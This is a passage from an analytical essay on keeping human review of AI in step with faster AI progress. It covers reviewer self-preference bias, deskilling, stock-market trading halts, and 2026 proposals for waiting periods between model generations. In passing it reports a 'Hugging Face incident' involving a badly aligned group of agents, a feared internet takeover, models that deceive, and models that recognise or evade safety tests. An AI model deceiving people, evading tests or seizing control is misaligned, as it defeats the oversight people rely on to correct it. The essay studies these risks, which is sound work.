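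Using a different model as the reviewer helps, because models are biased towards their own work. In the post *Self-attribution bias*, a model ranked correct code above incorrect code 99 percent of the time on a fixed set of examples, but 89 percent of the time when it judged code it had just written. A company that tested its reviewer only on the fixed examples would have expected about one ranking error in a hundred, but would have got eleven when the model reviewed its own new code. The bias was lower when one model judged another's work.

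Hiding who wrote the work can help too. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025) found that altering text to make its authorship harder to recognise made AI judges more accurate, although some kinds of alteration didn't work. Feng also warns that training could amplify self-preference if models learn from their own judgements.

Neither remedy is certain to remove errors that models share. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence that models also favour answers from other models in the same family, even after researchers account for the quality of the answers. This may be because models prefer a familiar style. If so, hiding the author's name would make little difference, and a reviewer from another company might share the preference if it had learned from similar text.

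Evidence from outside the models is a better safeguard. In a 12-week experiment, 936 AI agents wrote 936 studies and criticised one another's work. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that the agents often corrected their own claims in public, but that reviews based only on the text missed flaws, including errors in the code, that were caught by running the code and examining the data. Such checks work for software and data analysis, much as machine-checked proof works for mathematics. They help less with a proposed law, because nobody can observe its effects until it is in force.

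### Reviewers who lose their skill

People might check the AI reviewers, but relying on AI could make them worse at checking. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that reviewers keep their judgement by practising the work that AI now does for them. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may stop noticing when an important clause is missing. Each task that people hand over to AI would then slightly weaken their review of the next one.

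People also tend to trust a system that is usually right. In flight simulators, professional pilots missed problems the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts, in about 55 percent of cases where they had the information to catch the error. This is good evidence that experts over-rely on automation, but weaker evidence that they lose skill, since the pilots could have spotted the errors if they had looked. Anthropic's study of how people use AI does not predict widespread deskilling.

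The World Economic Forum recommends that reviewers regularly practise working without AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot, and that rules require reviewers to show they can overrule a system. Practice takes time from review, so a team that worked unaided one day in five would need a quarter more staff to review the same amount.

Practice also can't keep people ahead of systems that outperform them at their best. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65 percent correctly and the leading model of 2026 about 94 percent. If their errors were independent, the expert would be right on about 11 percent of the questions that only one of them answered correctly. An expert who overruled the model whenever they disagreed would usually replace a right answer with a wrong one.

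Checking an answer can be easier than finding it. An expert who could not have designed a molecule may still be able to read the results of a trial, and an AI can point to the most important evidence. The expert then needs a different skill, knowing what evidence to demand, and has to keep practising it.

### Decisions people cannot leave to AI

Some decisions would remain with people even if AI reviewers were excellent. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people can't leave every problem to later, better AI, because some problems will arrive before there is a trustworthy superintelligence to solve them. Some solutions also have to be in place before then. For example, a group that already has decisive power has little reason to sign an agreement to share it.

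In their thought experiment of a century compressed into a decade, the European empires end, and 30 newly independent states then form and write constitutions within a single year. AI could draft 30 constitutions in an hour and point out the contradictions in each, but the people who would live under them would still have to consent, and consent that AI advisers had hurried or manufactured might not last.

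People can do some of the slow work in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting now on AI tools for negotiation and advice, removing rules that needlessly keep advanced AI out of government, and designing institutions before anyone needs them. Similarly, OpenAI has a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. Managers have already settled the hardest question, so the person on duty only has to apply the answer. But a rule written in advance covers only the situations its writers foresaw, and faster change would produce more situations they didn't foresee.

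## Slowing change to match review

When people can't review change any faster, they may be able to slow the change down. Stock exchanges do this because computers can trade much faster than people can work out why prices are moving. Some AI companies now propose something similar for AI research, a required waiting period before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one.

### Trading halts after the 2010 crash

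On 6 May 2010, an investment firm was using a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. By 2:45 p.m., the program had sold about 35,000 contracts into a rapidly falling market, and long-term investors together were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors would buy. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came in, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

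The software guards against a chain reaction in which investors' standing orders to sell at a certain price are triggered one after another, because each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. According to the futures trade association FIA, the five-second pause lets traders submit new orders, which the exchange can match against the waiting sell orders. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with starting the recovery. The company was praising its own safeguard, but CFTC and SEC (2010) also date the start of the rebound to the pause. The market remained fragile, though, with far fewer orders waiting than before the crash.

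Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to understand a crash. Regulators afterwards introduced or revised rules that allow more time. The SEC, which regulates US stock markets, approved five-minute pauses for single stocks in June 2010 and a more precise version in May 2012.

| What stops | Trigger | Length of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| E-Mini futures, 2010 | A cascade of standing sell orders | 5 seconds |
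| A single US stock | The price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| The whole US stock market | The S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 percent from the previous day's close | 15 minutes, unless it is after 3:25 p.m. |
| The whole US stock market | The S&P 500 falls 20 percent | The rest of the day |

The market-wide halts stopped trading on four days in March 2020, according to the broker TD Ameritrade.

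Evidence on whether pauses help is mixed. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, studied the pauses that US exchanges introduced after the crash. During a pause, traders got closer to a price that reflected the available information. But the pauses made prices more volatile and trading harder afterwards. Traders also changed their behavior when they expected a pause.

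Kasahara and Yamada, in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found better results in Tokyo. The exchange there sets its triggers in yen, so the percentage move that stops trading varies with a stock's price. This let the researchers separate the effect of a pause from the effect of the price move that caused it. Prices were calmer after a pause because traders had used it to place orders against the earlier price move. But pauses did less for volatile stocks that had already been falling, especially when the whole market was going down.

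An exchange also has two advantages over anyone trying to pace AI. It can measure its trigger instantly, whereas METR's estimate of one model's time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours, and it can stop everyone who trades there at once.

### The 2026 proposals

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short public letter. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow too fast for people to understand or control the results. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and they don't yet have the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

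Amodei, Boaz Barak and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the open letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that some signatories had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and thinks it might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

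On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called on companies to slow down. He had two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet. His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, much like that of employees.
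2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others.

Amodei did not support the 2023 open letter that called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He thinks a pause then made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour. He believes an extra year or two to study them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

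On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is the waiting period, during which a developer could not use a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later ones. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the main passage.

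Amodei wants a rule of this kind because recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data, which worries almost nobody. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, and that successor might build the next, without any person understanding the process. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

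Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay and the company would extend it if its safety work was not far enough along by January.

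A single six-week delay moves all later models back by six weeks, after which development can continue at its old pace. A waiting period applies to every new frontier model, so its effect adds up.

### How much a wait could slow development

Suppose a company needs g days to develop each generation of models and then waits w days, during which all work on the next generation stops. Each generation then takes g + w days, and the pace of development, compared with no wait, is

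g / (g + w)

The table gives the result for Anthropic's 14 days and for both ends of the proposed legal range.

| Length of a generation | Pace with a 14-day wait | Pace with a 60-day wait | Pace with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 90% | 67% | 57% |
| 60 days | 81% | 50% | 40% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |
| 10 days | 42% | 14% | 10% |

A fixed wait between generations slows fast development more than slow development. If AI cut the time to develop a generation from 120 days to 30, a company without a wait would produce generations four times as often. With a 90-day wait, the interval between generations would fall only from 210 days to 120, so they would arrive 1.75 times as often. The company could not produce more than about four generations a year, however fast it worked.

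A wait between model generations would help reviewers most if AI research accelerated sharply. If each generation took 30 days, an average of 1.4 new ones would arrive in the six weeks a developer might need to correct a model. Adding a 60-day wait after each generation would reduce that average to about 0.5.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait is too short for most of the oversight described earlier. It contains ten working days, half the time given as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks in the EU's code of practice, though more than the three working days that the UK AI Security Institute had with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI took 55 days to go from the first sign of the Hugging Face incident to a diagnosis, which even a 60-day wait would only just have covered.

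### Why the real slowdown would be smaller

The rule would bar only the newest model during the wait, so researchers could keep working by themselves and with every older model. The formula assumes that work stops. If researchers worked half as fast without the newest model, they would do 30 days' worth of research during a 60-day wait. A 120-day generation would then take 150 days instead of 180, and the pace would be 80 percent instead of 67. A 30-day generation would be ready just as the wait ended, for a pace of 50 percent instead of 33.

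Even half speed is probably too pessimistic an estimate for 2026. If AI has nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, as METR found, researchers would work at roughly half speed with no AI at all, and faster with last season's model.

Older models would help less during the wait if each generation were far better at research than the one before. If researchers worked only a tenth as fast without the newest model, a generation that takes 30 days without a wait would take 84 days with a 60-day wait. That is 36 percent of the pace without a wait, close to the simple formula's result. The wait would slow research only a little while AI's contribution is modest, but a great deal in a runaway feedback loop, when people would most need the time.

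Each generation also includes work that doesn't need the newest model. A company can order chips, prepare data or continue a training run while it waits. Work on safety and security is exempt from Anthropic's bar, and the line between that work and other research is blurred. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as alignment research, but it would also make the model a better research assistant.

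### Larger steps and uses outside research

A waiting period limits how often new generations arrive but not how much each one differs from the last. It also gives companies a reason to put more change into each generation. With a 60-day wait, four 30-day generations would take 360 days under the simple formula. A company that combined them into one 120-day generation would wait only once and finish in 180 days. The work would probably take longer than that without intermediate models to help the researchers, but the company might still finish sooner than it would with four separate generations. Reviewers would then face one large change instead of four smaller ones, and would lose the intermediate models that Barak expects people to learn from.

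A company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counts as "significantly greater". To prevent this, a regulator would have to compare each model with the last one that went through a full wait, and would need tests good enough to measure the difference. Traders changed their behaviour when they expected a pause in trading, and AI developers would have much longer to plan.

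Amodei's proposals include checkpoints, which could limit the size of the steps. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a developer whose model reached a set level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it. Unlike a waiting period, which ends on a fixed date unless the agency extends it, a checkpoint would hold the model back until the evidence was good enough. But checkpoints depend on reliable tests, and would be weaker if models could recognise or evade those tests.

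The waiting period also covers only AI research. Unless another rule stopped it, a developer could sell the new model to banks, hospitals and armies from the first day of the wait. Companies could also run more copies of existing models, about 25 percent more after 90 days if computing power for running AI grows 2.5-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate. And the wait would not slow down a military that approved targets too quickly.

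A 90-day wait between generations would help legislators, but they would still fall behind. The EU's AI Act took 40 months to go from proposal to entry into force. In that time, a developer that needs 30 days per generation could produce 40 generations, or ten with the wait.

### Using the time

A delay would only postpone the same problems unless people used the time. Amodei names four uses for it: operating monitoring and training systems more carefully, researching alignment, studying what happens inside models (interpretability), and improving testing.

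Anthropic's six-week delay is an example of what this might look like. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also began assessing major new algorithms before using them in training, to see whether they would make models harder to monitor.

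Moving staff in this way affects both the pace of change and the capacity for review, because people who had been making models more capable now work on checking them. The count of security fixes is weaker evidence. It shows that staff were busy and that the company had many flaws to repair, but it is little help in predicting whether the next model will be better aligned.

Outside reviewers need access as well as time. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the promise of embedded evaluators excellent but says it has not fully held up in practice. Companies have let evaluators in without giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect intellectual property. An evaluator who spent half of a 60-day wait negotiating for data would have only 30 days to study the model.

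### Whether to stop altogether

Some critics think slowing down is not enough. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver ought to stop. In September, he took Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading the details in November, he revised that figure to 85.

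Häggström calculates that if six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control, and no progress happened during the waits, six 14-day waits would gain 84 days. He adds that six generations may be a gross overestimate. The same calculation for the proposed legal wait gives 360 to 540 days, or about one to one and a half years, which is towards the lower end of the extra time Amodei hopes for. Häggström acknowledges the longer proposal but objects that Anthropic won't adopt it unless its competitors do too.

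Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay large benefits. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of how Anthropic would notice if it were wrong. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it, since the worry about authoritarian states would then no longer apply.

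The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous the next few generations of AI are. A year's delay could matter a great deal if most of the danger comes from faults that people could find and repair with more time, but it is a poor substitute for stopping if those generations probably lead to catastrophe, as Häggström believes. We can't tell which is true by calculating waiting periods.

### Capture by the companies or the regulator

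Other critics fear the regulation more than the speed of change. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that everything in Amodei's plan depends on the regulator. Freedom Bunker reports his view that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could block it. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and use them to keep newcomers out.

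This objection is stronger against the plan's mandatory tests and audits, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. A waiting period mainly burdens the leading company. If that company were 90 days ahead of a rival and only it had to wait 90 days, it could lose its entire lead in one generation. Amodei also takes two positions that are inconvenient for a large AI company. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes letting companies escape liability for harm just because they complied with federal rules.

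Le Pogam's point about officials still applies, because an agency with the power to extend a wait "substantially" could favour one company over another or hold back a model for political reasons. Legislators could reduce this risk by setting a maximum extension, requiring published reasons and allowing appeals.

### Whether anyone would comply

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is sticking to a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. The company also decides what counts as capabilities research. In a filing on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month. Because false statements in such a filing carry legal risk, *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that the company did postpone something, but notes that Anthropic's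 products went on sale as usual.

Amodei's answer is embedded evaluators, who could check a company's practices from the inside. METR has agreed to assess Anthropic in this way. Its evaluators could check a 14-day bar by looking at records of which models the research teams used, if they had access to them.

Competitors have responded unevenly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX backed the September essay, and that OpenAI had paused training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks. Yet Google went on to release four Gemini 4 models by 18 November. When the main exchange for a European share halts trading, trading elsewhere mostly stops too, because investors wait for the main exchange to set a price. AI developers have the opposite incentive, because they can use the time a rival spends waiting to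 catch up.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Amodei argues that the United States has room for some delay because its leading models are generally 6 to 12 months ahead of China's. If American companies alone waited 90 days per generation and Chinese developers kept their pace, by simple division that lead would last two to four generations. It might last longer, because Chinese developers would have fewer advances to copy. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates, and doubts that China would advance the frontier far on its own. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*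 reports that Amodei also wants to preserve the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft and unauthorised copying of models.

An agreement with China would make the lead less important, but each side would have to trust the other to comply. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa lists the levels of agreement that Amodei considers possible, from a ban on clearly dangerous uses, through joint testing before release and a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, to a general slowdown or pause. He thinks a general slowdown or pause is unlikely soon because it would be hard to verify. A waiting period may be hard to verify too, because it restricts what researchers ask a model to do inside their own datacentre, and a forbidden experiment may look much like a permitted one from outside.

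Even a purely American rule would take time to pass. Amodei therefore wants companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, although competition law may prevent them from coordinating their pace unless the government exempts them. If Congress took two years to enact a waiting period, developers working at 120 days per generation would complete six generations before it applied, which is the number Häggström assumed were left.
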